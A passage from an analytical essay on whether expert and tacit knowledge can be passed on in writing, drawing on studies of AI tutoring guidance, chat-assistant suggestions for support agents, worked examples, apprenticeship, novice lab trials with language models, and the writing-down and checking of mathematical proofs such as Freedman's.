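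Format cannot fully explain the difference, because the guidance that GPT-4o wrote without conversations also included two steps about encouragement and did no better than the experts' account. However, the novices in each group saw only one version of their guidance, although GPT-4o had written ten, so some of the difference may be due to which version Cho's team picked.

In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using each kind of guidance. The eight-step guidance again did better than the experts' account, this time by 0.25 points. But general tips from a college's tutoring website, which were not about mathematics, did about as well overall as the eight-step guidance. They scored lower on usefulness and as high or higher on caring. This makes it hard to credit the whole gain to a hidden skill of mathematics teachers, though the conversations seem to have added something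 about how to correct a mistake.

The scores also depend on the grader. GPT-4o rated its own guided replies above those of the expert teachers, which might mean that the replies were better or that GPT-4o is biased toward its own style. Cho and colleagues repeated the grading with another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, and got similar results. Eight experienced tutors also rated 40 of the replies without knowing where they came from. Their ranking agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (correlation 0.79) but only moderately on usefulness (0.54), which matters more for learning arithmetic. No children read the replies, so the study did not measure whether anyone learned more.

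Cho and colleagues conclude that their results reaffirm Polanyi's point that people know more than they can tell. The results fit that idea, but another, simpler explanation is that four interviews and a list of options are a poor way to teach beginners. A fairer test would have asked the experts to write eight plain instructions of their own.

### Suggestions during customer chats

A company may want to pass on its best workers' habits without writing them down as rules. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a business software company. An AI tool read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

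Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, and the most skilled fifth did not measurably improve. Less experienced agents also gained more. Agents in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems per hour, compared with an average of about two per hour before the tool arrived, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 resolutions per hour in two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months.

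This is what one would expect if the tool passed on top performers' habits, because top performers already had those habits. In a 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported "suggestive evidence" that it did. They later compared the wording of chats and found that weaker agents came to write more like stronger ones. The similarity between the two groups rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 is identical meaning. They caution that changes in what customers asked about could also have affected the wording.

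The best evidence that agents learned something comes from outages, when the tool showed no suggestions. Agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This gain appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem.

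None of this shows that the agents learned the top performers' tacit knowledge. The tool also supplied links to the company's technical documents, which were already explicit, and it improved the English of agents who mostly worked in the Philippines. Any competent writing assistant might help weak agents more than strong ones. To separate these explanations, the company would have had to train a second tool on ordinary agents' chats and compare the two.

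A randomized experiment at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba gives another reason for caution. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each customer's chat. Agents worked faster and customers gave them higher ratings, with the largest gains among weaker agents. But customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, so there is no sign that agents on average had become better at solving problems. The best agents got lower ratings, and more of their customers came back. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents divided their attention among several chats.

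### Putting the examples into the tree

A tree of written questions that draws only on interviews with an expert captures only what the expert can say. Finding the rest requires records of what the expert did, preferably alongside what a novice did in the same situation. Hospitals, call centres and tutoring companies keep many such records. For a skill like kneading, someone has to film or measure the work first, and a written description of the film may leave out the detail that matters.

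Workers also need to see many examples together. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o only one to three conversations, the resulting guidance was unreliable and led to replies that scored around or below the expert teachers' level. With more conversations, the scores rose above that level and then stopped improving. The exchange about Mike's cookies, with both replies, is about 300 characters long, so a worker under Ought's 400-character limit could read only one exchange of that length. From that one exchange, the worker would reasonably conclude that experts draw pictures and that praise makes no difference, since the novice praised the child too.

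Each worker in the tree could list every difference between one pair of replies, and other workers could count which differences recur. This should work for something as visible as an opening compliment. It will fail if workers leave out the difference that matters because it looks trivial in a single pair or because they have no word for it. Biederman had 18 photographs for years and still needed Carlson to tell him where to look.

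Testing a proposed rule is much easier to divide among workers. Eighteen workers could each receive one photograph and the question "Does the bead bulge outward?", and another could compare their answers with the chicks' known sexes. None would need to know how anyone thought of the rule. Similarly, people may be unable to follow how a language model found a rule by reading hundreds of conversations at once, but they can read the rule and try it on new cases. They cannot do this with the customer-support tool, because it passed on what it had learned only through individual suggestions, never as a rule.

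## Demonstrations, worked examples and apprenticeship

Biederman and Shiffrar's rule for sorting chicks fits on one sheet, but a novice who has read it still doesn't know how hard to press on a live bird. People usually learn this by watching someone skilled and then practising beside them. Teachers can supplement a stated rule in several ways, some of which work in writing.

One rule of algebra is that you may do the same thing to both sides of an equation. This does not tell a beginner what to do first when asked to find *a* in c(a + b) = f. A worked example, which applies the rule to one case step by step, does:

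1. c(a + b) = f
2. a + b = f/c
3. a = f/c − b

The beginner can see that the division comes first. The three lines contain about 35 characters, so they would fit easily within Ought's 400-character message limit.

A demonstration shows the form and timing of a movement, such as how a baker turns the dough. An apprenticeship adds practice, correction and membership of a group that does the work.

| Channel | What it adds to a stated rule | What a written message can carry |
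|---|---|---|
| Worked example | The choices that the rule leaves open, made for one case | All of it, if the case consists of words, numbers or symbols |
| Demonstration | The form and timing of movements | Measurements and a description, but not the sight of the movement |
| Practice | The ability to carry out the rule | An exercise, which the learner still has to do |
| Correction | What this particular learner is getting wrong | A reply to an attempt, if the learner can describe the attempt accurately |
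| Membership | Real work to do, and a sense of whom to trust and what is good enough | Advice about these things, but not a place in the group |

### Studying solutions instead of solving problems

In 1985 the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper tested worked examples on school students who were learning to solve equations like the one above. One group solved every problem themselves, while the other alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar problem. The second group finished sooner, and in a later test they solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but they did no better on problems with a different structure.

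Many later experiments have found this worked-example effect. In 2023 Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues pooled 55 studies of mathematics and found an average gain of 0.48 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to just inside the top third. Sweller's explanation is that beginners who search for a solution have to keep the goal, the current step and the possible moves in mind at once, which leaves little attention for noticing the pattern.

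Examples can also hinder people who already know the subject. Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) taught trade apprentices to program industrial control circuits. Examples helped most at first, but apprentices with more training learned more by solving problems. In 2025 Tetzlaff and colleagues found the same reversal across 60 experiments on various kinds of help. Beginners learned about 0.5 standard deviations more with extra help, while people who already knew the subject learned about 0.4 standard deviations less. Perhaps the more knowledgeable learners had to read steps they didn't need and reconcile them with their own method.

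These experiments measured what students could do later, without the examples. A limited-context worker can look at the example while answering, so the example only has to suit that question. But someone has to choose an example with the right structure, which, like writing a good question, takes some understanding of the problem.

### Coaching and belonging

A pupil cannot watch a good reader make sense of a difficult paragraph the way an apprentice tailor can watch the master cut cloth. In 1989 Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed "cognitive apprenticeship", in which experts make their thinking visible by talking through a task as they do it. The expert then watches the students try, gives hints and does the parts they can't yet manage (scaffolding), and gradually withdraws this help. The students also explain their own reasoning, compare it with the expert's and eventually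 choose problems for themselves.

One of their models was Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who invited students to bring him problems he had never seen. The students saw him follow false leads and decide when to give up on them. A tidy worked example leaves this out, though a transcript could include it.

Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown developed a method in which a teacher and pupils take turns asking questions about a text, summarising it, clarifying it and predicting what comes next. In a small pilot study, poor readers' comprehension scores rose from about 15% to 85% over roughly 20 sessions. The teachers conveyed this skill entirely in words, but they could hear each attempt and remember the last one, so they knew how much help to give.

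Withdrawing help shows whether a learner has acquired anything. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which a language model gave programming students feedback on their errors during the first half of each module. Almost all the benefits disappeared when the feedback stopped. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students whose model guided them through problems had no consistent advantage while practicing. In one later quiz without help, however, they scored 23 points higher than students who had no model (95% confidence interval 5 to 39). Their lead in the final exam was smaller and could have been due to chance. A tree of questions that gives every worker full help every time could still produce good answers, but it has no stage at which a worker learns to manage without help.

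In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger described learning as a change in how someone takes part in a community. Newcomers start with real but minor work, which Lave and Wenger called legitimate peripheral participation. Apprentice tailors in Liberia, for example, sewed on buttons and hemmed cuffs before they learned to cut cloth. This taught them how a garment fits together, and mistakes in hemming cost less than mistakes in cutting. The arrangement failed for some apprentice meat cutters in American supermarkets, who spent their days wrapping meat in a separate room where they could not see the experienced cutters at work.

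Lave and Wenger also distinguished talking about a practice from talking within it, as when one tailor warns another that a seam is pulling. Written questions to an expert mostly draw out talk about the practice. Anderson, Reder and Simon objected in 1996 that supporters of the situated view underrate abstract instruction, and cited Biederman and Shiffrar's chick-sexing sheet as a success. The sheet is weaker evidence than they suggested, because its readers sorted only photographs.

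Apprentices usually watch, practise, receive correction and belong to the group at the same time, so descriptions of apprenticeship cannot show how much each contributes. Experiments can test some of these separately.

### Making stone tools

Morgan and colleagues (2015) had people learn to strike sharp flakes from a stone, as human ancestors did over two million years ago. They compared five conditions. Learners in the first saw only finished flakes, and those in the second also watched a tutor make some. In the third, the tutor could also teach in simple ways, such as slowing down or correcting a grip. The tutor could add gestures in the fourth and speech in the fifth. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) write in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* that results in this experiment improved from the first condition to the last, but that learners taught with speech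 and gestures did not do significantly better on any of six measures than those taught with gestures but no speech.

The tutor in that experiment could always gesture as well as speak, so the experiment could not measure the effect of speech alone. Cataldo and colleagues tested this with 71 students, who each received either five minutes of teaching from the same tutor or no teaching.

| Teaching | Learners | Usable flakes, as a share of all flakes | Average cutting edge of a usable flake |
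|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15% | 18.8 mm |
| Speech alone | 23 | 19% | 18.6 mm |
| Gesture alone | 27 | 27% | 24.7 mm |
| Gesture and speech | 11 | 30% | 28.7 mm |

Learners taught only through speech did no better than learners who had no teaching on any of four measures, and did worse than those taught by gesture. Yet they were more satisfied with their instruction than the untaught learners on two of three questions. People may feel that an explanation has helped when it hasn't improved their work, so a questioner can't rely on a learner's word that an answer was useful.

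The groups were small, and the researcher who measured the flakes had also helped to run the sessions. Five minutes is also very short. Nobody in the experiment could go back to written instructions after each failure, or write to the tutor to ask why the stone kept crumbling. The experiment is good evidence that a few minutes of talk cannot replace seeing the movement, but much weaker evidence about a long correspondence.

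In a basket-making experiment, *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* found teaching useful but not essential, and suggests that people can often work out how someone made a simple object by examining it. It is easier to see how the strips cross in a finished basket than to tell from a stone flake where and at what angle the maker struck the stone.

### A wheel and a written theory

Derex and colleagues (2019) asked whether people need to understand a device to improve it. Participants worked in chains of five, each trying to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by sliding weights along its four spokes. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the settings and speeds of the last two.

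Weights near the hub make the wheel faster because it is easier to turn, and an imbalance in the right position gives it a faster start. The wheels got faster along the chains, but later participants were no better than the first at predicting which of two wheels would win.

In half the chains, each person also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. This did not produce faster wheels or better overall understanding. Most theories covered only one of the two effects. People who received such a theory learned about that effect at the expense of the other and tried a narrower range of settings.

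Researchers disagree about how far to generalise from this. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* concludes that techniques can improve without accurate understanding as long as people copy successful solutions, although teaching and language make improvement more likely. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes the opposing view that people must reason about causes for technology to accumulate. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* reports that a second study with the same kind of wheel found that understanding helped.

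The wheel and track also never changed. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works are stuck when their materials or surroundings change. It borrows an example from Plato's *Meno* of a traveller going to the town of Larissa. Someone who has memorised the road will get there, but someone who also knows why it is the right road is better off if the road is closed.

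Written questions to experts often ask for theories, and an expert's theory may be as incomplete as those of the wheel builders. Asking also for the settings the expert tried and their results, including failures, can reduce the risk of being misled. A worker who received these with the theory could notice that a fast wheel did not fit it, while one who received only the theory would have no reason to doubt it.

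### Novices in a laboratory

Biologists often say that laboratory work has to be learned in person. Olvera, for example, argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, not reading. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far novices could get without a mentor. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five molecular-biology tasks. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through.

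Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three tasks that made up the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled all five estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have done slight harm or a great deal of good. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the people with models to complete the workflow, and 12% of those without.

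Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the group with models rated it above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video conveys sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than text does. This is plausible and fits the results with stone tools. But the ratings are opinions, and comparing YouTube with each model separately divides the credit the models would get as a group.

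The results for growing human cells in the laboratory are harder to reconcile with Olvera's view. This task depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the group without models succeeded, as did 69% of the group with them. Nobody taught the participants, but they had advantages that a worker answering one written question lacks. They had videos, weeks of practice and as many attempts as they liked. They could also see whether their cells were growing, which gave them some of the correction a mentor would have provided.

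Some failures that looked like poor manual skill began with mistakes made before the bench work. In one task, participants first had to choose the right materials and method. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the notebooks of the 60 participants who had access to models and had requested materials. In their final attempts, 27 had used the wrong materials and four others the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded, however skilful they were, and 12 of them did. That is 20% of the 60 but 41% of the 29, though people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They think a trial with newer models could find a larger benefit.

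Hong and colleagues point out that novices may also not have known what to ask or when to doubt a reply. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. One of the organisers, writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, notes that such a trial measures the combined effect of what a model can do and how well people use it. For example, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can show a model what a novice can't describe.

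The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more optimistic. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in AISI's internal studies, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rates, and the most motivated participants may have put more effort into everything, including consulting the model. Models first outperformed experts in mid-2025 in AISI's tests of advice based on images of laboratory problems.

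### Written questions about biology

Language models helped novices much more when the task was itself written. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little experience of biology eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks, some of which took many hours. Their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with language models. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that experts also attempted. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the laboratory trial, so better models cannot account for the difference between the two studies. However, the participants and measures of success also differed.

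A novice can copy a model's answer to a written question, but has to carry out its advice at the bench. Even on written questions, the novices often made the models' answers worse. On one set, models working alone scored 49%, and novices using models scored 25%. The models did well at reproducing an expert's performance in writing, but these scores are no evidence that the novices became experts. On one set of short questions, novices with models beat the best model, 28% to 21%, but a few participants had found some of those questions posted online.

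Models gave no measurable advantage on the one set of tasks where every novice received the most important research paper at the start. Novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the novices only had to interpret the paper, not search for the right literature. The result is uncertain because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. If Zhang and colleagues' explanation is right, a single well-chosen document can sometimes help a novice as much as a model that answers questions.

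### Examples in a prompt

People can also teach a language model by example. A user can put several customer messages in the prompt, each labelled "urgent" or "not urgent", and end with an unlabelled one. The model continues the pattern by labelling it. The examples don't change the model's stored numbers, so they only have an effect while they are in the prompt. This is a written form of demonstration, since the user shows what to do without stating a rule, and may not be able to state one.

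What models learn from such examples is not obvious. In 2022 Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text and answer to expect. But when Wei and colleagues systematically reversed the labels in 2023, the largest models tended to follow the reversed pattern, while small ones mostly ignored it. So larger models can learn a rule from examples even when it contradicts what they learned in training. In 2024 Agarwal and colleagues found that accuracy on many tasks kept rising as they added hundreds or thousands of examples to the prompt.

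Models can also learn from the results of earlier attempts, much as the wheel builders did. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) had language models choose genes to test over several rounds of an experiment. The prompt always listed the genes already tested, but only sometimes gave the results. Models from several families chose better when the prompt included the results, although an earlier study had found that feedback made little difference.

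Examples may not help a model with problems it can already solve, and may even make it less accurate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that examples consistently reduced the accuracy of its reasoning model R1, and advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the form of the answer. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that worked examples no longer improved strong models' reasoning beyond a plain instruction to think step by step, and mostly showed the desired format. This resembles the reversal in advanced human learners, though the cause may differ.

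Examples should be most useful when an expert can make a judgment but can't state an adequate rule for it. Suppose a nurse rates her worry about patients from 0 to 4 but can't say how. She could give a model twenty old bedside notes with the score she gave each patient, and ask it to score a new one. Adding any rules she can state would probably help, because in Cho's tutoring experiment, novices who saw three expert replies did better when they also had the eight written steps. But the examples will still omit anything she noticed and didn't write down, such as a look in a patient's eyes.

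A supervisor could read all twenty notes and still not know which details the model relied on. To find out, they could change one detail at a time, for instance by deleting the line about a patient ringing four times in the night, and see whether the score changed.

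## Mathematical understanding and written proof

A mathematical proof, unlike a nurse's bedside notes, should omit nothing that matters. It argues from stated definitions and assumptions in steps that a qualified reader can check, and in a fully formal proof the steps are small enough for a computer to check. Yet mathematicians report that they can check every line of a proof and still not understand it. If text fails to convey expertise even in mathematics, the cause can't be missing sights, sounds or movements.

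A school example shows what they mean. The whole numbers from 1 to n add up to

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

One proof that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 checks the formula for n = 1, then shows that if it works for one number it works for the next, because adding n + 1 to n(n + 1)/2 gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. This proof is complete, but a reader could check it without learning where the formula came from. Another proof writes the numbers in a row and again underneath in reverse order. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together make n(n + 1), and one row makes half of that. A reader who has understood this can also add up 5, 8, 11 and so on to 50. There are 16 numbers and each column adds up to 55, so the sum is half of 16 × 55, which is 440.

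### How understanding spreads among mathematicians

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer and Fields medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians mainly produce human understanding, and that theorems are only part of it. His example was the derivative, which measures how fast something is changing. People can think of it as a speed at one instant, the slope of a line that touches a curve, a set of rules for manipulating symbols, or what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. Thurston said that these are different ways of thinking, and that the differences start to disappear once people translate them into formal definitions.

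He also estimated how long it takes to pass on a major new proof within a specialist field. One mathematician can often explain it to another in minutes. A talk on it takes an hour, and a paper runs to 15 or 20 pages that specialists need hours or days to read. In conversation, people draw, gesture and focus on whatever the listener finds difficult. These estimates come from experience, not measurement. A listener may accept steps that a careful reader would check.

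The time needed to explain a proof depends heavily on who is listening. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain some parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour with analysts, and that the reverse was true for other parts. There were also parts that nobody there could have absorbed in an hour, because they lacked the underlying concepts.

Thurston had learned this from an earlier failure. As a young man he proved striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. He published the most important ones in papers that relied on unexplained background he had picked up from colleagues. Within a few years most people had left the field, partly because newcomers could not follow the proofs. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he wrote notes that tried to convey how he thought, and sent them to about 1,200 people. Readers called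 the notes inspiring but said their seminars had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. He concluded that mathematicians had wanted his ways of thinking more than his proof.

Thurston had a stake in the debate. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was replying to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, and that he never fully published the proof in question.

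Jaffe and Quinn's *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* accepts that papers are a poor introduction to a subject, but argues that most mathematicians have to rely on the literature, especially those who work far from the main centres or a generation later. Thurston had written that documents support mathematical knowledge but are not primary. He cited Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed because of its main ideas long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied that the details were still inconclusive and that written documents "really are primary". The proof did have a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor worked around in 1994. So the experts had judged the approach well, but the proof still needed the missing steps.

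### Methods and abilities

In "Why Do We Prove Theorems?" (1999), the philosopher of mathematics Yehuda Rav imagined a machine that instantly reveals whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would be a disaster if mathematicians stopped writing proofs, because proofs contain methods that people reuse elsewhere. For example, attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, had produced powerful methods for counting primes without settling the conjecture.

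Rav's argument does not support the idea that mathematical knowledge cannot be written down, because the methods are in the proofs. But readers have to extract them. Someone could read the proof with the two rows of numbers and remember only the formula.

Jeremy Avigad suggested in 2008 that understanding a proof consists of a set of abilities. A person who understands a proof can fill in a step when a sceptic asks, outline the argument, pick out the main idea and show where each assumption is used. They can often adapt the argument to another problem. This account lets an examiner test each ability with written questions instead of trusting people's feeling that they have understood. That feeling is unreliable. Cataldo's toolmakers, for example, were pleased with spoken teaching that had not improved their work.

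The account also suggests a reply to Thurston. An author could write down the outline, the main idea and the role of each assumption alongside the proof. If that is all a reader needs, the missing understanding is only what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which nobody has yet written down. Thurston's own view was closer to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he wrote in 2010 that "mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians". The history of one famous proof provides evidence for both views.

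### The proof that almost nobody could read

In 1981 Michael Freedman proved the topological Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. *Topological 4-manifolds*, by Kosanović, Orson and colleagues, states it in one line: every topological homotopy 4-sphere is homeomorphic to the ordinary 4-sphere. A homotopy sphere shares certain basic features with a sphere, and two spaces are homeomorphic if a continuous, reversible map matches up their points.

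The smooth version of the conjecture also requires the match to preserve the structure needed for calculus, and that version is false. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers that OpenAI released in December 2026, which construct spheres that match the ordinary one topologically but not smoothly. These results do not affect Freedman's theorem.

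To prove the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, Freedman had to show that he could pull certain surfaces apart. In higher dimensions, mathematicians do this by sliding one surface off the other along a disc. In four dimensions, the disc may cross itself. Andrew Casson had proposed using a second disc to remove the first one's crossings, a third to remove the second one's, and so on forever. Freedman proved that the resulting infinite tower is topologically the same as an ordinary thickened disc. The disc embedding theorem, which grew out of this work, gives conditions under which mathematicians can replace self-crossing discs with discs that do not cross themselves.

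Quanta Magazine's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (2021) describes how Freedman's topology proof was nearly lost. Freedman presented it over two evenings in August 1981 to about ten leading mathematicians. His mentor, Robert Edwards, recalled that everyone found the talks incomprehensible. After two more days of conversation, Edwards saw that the argument worked. When he reviewed the paper for a journal, he wrote a page of notes for every page of proof. He eventually told the editors that it was correct, although he had not had time to check it fully. The paper appeared in 1982, still essentially an outline. A book by Freedman and Quinn followed in 1990, but it assumed background that almost no reader had.

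People could still learn the proof from someone who knew it. Ray says in *Flächen in 4-dimensionalen Räumen* that mathematicians in the 1980s learned the details in seminars and discussions and wrote few of them down. Later researchers mostly used the result without knowing the proof, and some doubted that it was right. Eventually hardly anyone under 40 understood it.

In 2013 Peter Teichner, who had learned the proof from Freedman in the early 1990s, arranged for him to explain it again to about 50 young mathematicians in 12 lectures by video link. According to *Bing Topology & Casson Handles* (2013), a group nicknamed "Team Freedman" then revised the lecture notes, with Edwards and Teichner as coaches. The result was *The Disc Embedding Theorem* (2021), a book of nearly 500 pages with 20 contributors. Its editors wanted a motivated undergraduate to be able to learn the proof in a semester.

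| What readers lacked | How the writers supplied it |
|---|---|
| Steps that the 1982 outline skipped | They worked out the argument in full and wrote down many details for the first time |
| Bing topology, a specialised subject that Freedman used in an unexpected way | They included a thorough introduction |
| A sense of where the argument was going | They gave a summary, then a more detailed summary, then the full proof |
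| Corrections to a handful of errors in the 1982 article | They found and fixed the errors while writing |
| Part of the proof in the 1990 book | Three of the mathematicians involved published a repair in 2020 |

The last of these was a real gap. Two surfaces are algebraically dual if their crossings, counted with plus and minus signs, add up to one. They are geometrically dual if they cross exactly once. Surfaces with three crossings counted as +1, −1 and +1 are algebraically dual but not geometrically dual. The 1990 book's version of the theorem stated that geometrically dual spheres exist, and later arguments in the book relied on them. Powell, Ray and Teichner (2020), in *The 4-dimensional disc embedding theorem and dual spheres*, explain that one step of the proof introduced new discs that might hit the spheres anywhere, so the spheres might no longer be geometrically dual. The book's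 proof seems to have "tacitly assumed" that they would be. Powell and his colleagues filled the gap with familiar constructions and one new observation, that certain surfaces lie close enough to the crossings to avoid unwanted intersections.

An expert community can therefore fail to write down a mistake as easily as it can fail to write down knowledge. Quinn, who wrote most of the 1990 book, insisted three years later that the written record comes first, and this gap supports his view. Mathematicians used the theorem for decades before people who wanted to write everything down published a correction.

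The rescue is strong evidence that the missing part of the proof could be written down but hadn't been. It doesn't show that it could have been recovered from text alone, since the writers had the lectures, two coaches who already understood the proof, and Freedman himself. Readers may now be able to learn the proof from the book without that help. Members of the project have produced new research with Freedman's ideas, but a better test of the book would be new research by someone who had learned the proof only from it, which a worker who forgets everything after ten minutes could not do.

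*Freedman's Hard Decomposition Theorem*, a short article by Robion Kirby, shows how much shorter an explanation can be for the right reader. Kirby attended the 1981 conference. In 2021 Edwards wrote out, on two sheets of paper, the argument that had convinced him, and Kirby expanded it into the article, which treats a single troublesome point first, then two, three and infinitely many. Kirby adds that Freedman once gave him a fifteen-second version with a coloured graph. Kirby had known the theorem for decades, so the graph probably served mainly to remind him of an argument.

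Conversation does not always settle whether a proof is correct. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) mentions Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the *abc* conjecture, which only a handful of people can verify or understand. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him in Kyoto and left convinced that it had a serious gap, which he denied. Outsiders cannot easily tell a correct proof that few people can follow from an incorrect one.

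### Proofs that came before their explanations

In 2026 AI systems produced important results that people could check long before they understood them. On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a post on X. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* says he found it using the company's language model Fable 5.

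The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying. Roughly, if such a map can be reversed near every point, the conjecture was that it can be reversed everywhere at once. The counterexample turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

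Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the starting point can't be recovered from the result. The rest of the check is a standard calculation showing that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant always equals −2, which guarantees that the map can be reversed near each point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the example in the proof assistant Isabelle on the day of the announcement.

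The formulas don't show how anyone could have found them. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted the next day on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the determinant could have had over a thousand non-constant terms. All of them cancel, which looks like a miracle. He then rewrote an existing explanation using as little specialised algebra as he could.

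The main idea is to multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. For example, these three products are all equal to t³ − 6t² + 11t − 6:

- (t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6)
- (t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3)
- (t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2)

Someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which pair of factors it came from, so multiplication can't be reversed overall. But if they know that the pair was very close to the first one, the linear factor must be the one whose root is near 1, and they can recover both factors. So multiplication can be reversed nearby but not everywhere, which is what a counterexample needs. The remaining work is to fix the scale of the factors and restrict the problem to three dimensions.

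That restriction works only because a complicated-looking set is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verified this by calculation but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation". In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen instead explained which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but not their coefficients. By Avigad's standard, mathematicians soon understood much of the counterexample but not all of it. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations, so AI also helped with the explanation.

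A computer may also check one proof of a result while people understand another. OpenAI gave two proofs that the smooth Poincaré conjecture is false. Lean, another proof assistant, has checked the one that uses tools called monopoles. The other follows a programme that Kim Morrison helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted by this second proof but joked that it might be nonsense, because it had no Lean proof yet. Morrison set up a project to write one and invited others to contribute, with their AIs if they liked.

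A proof checker is in some ways the ideal limited-context worker, because it can verify each step without any account of why someone chose it. Given enough time, a tree of clerks could do the same, so mathematics is the clearest case in which people can check expert work without having the expertise. But someone still has to know what the checked statement means. GeekRadar points out that Lean accepted a proof that one exotic four-dimensional sphere exists, while OpenAI's papers also argue that there are infinitely many. A reader who did not know the difference might think Lean had checked both claims.

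### Putting 22 million answers on one sheet

Tao and Damek Davis launched a competition in March 2026 that tests how much mathematical skill a short text can convey. Tao's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026) explains that an earlier project had settled over 22 million true-or-false questions about algebraic laws. Contestants had to condense the lessons of those answers into a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes for a cheap language model. The limit is roughly 10,000 characters, about 25 times Ought's preferred message length.

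Each question is whether one law implies another. The symbol * stands for any operation that combines two things into one. If x = x * y for every x and y, then x = x * x for every x, because y can be x. The reverse implication is false. If * picks the larger of two numbers, x * x is always x, but 1 * 2 is 2 instead of 1.

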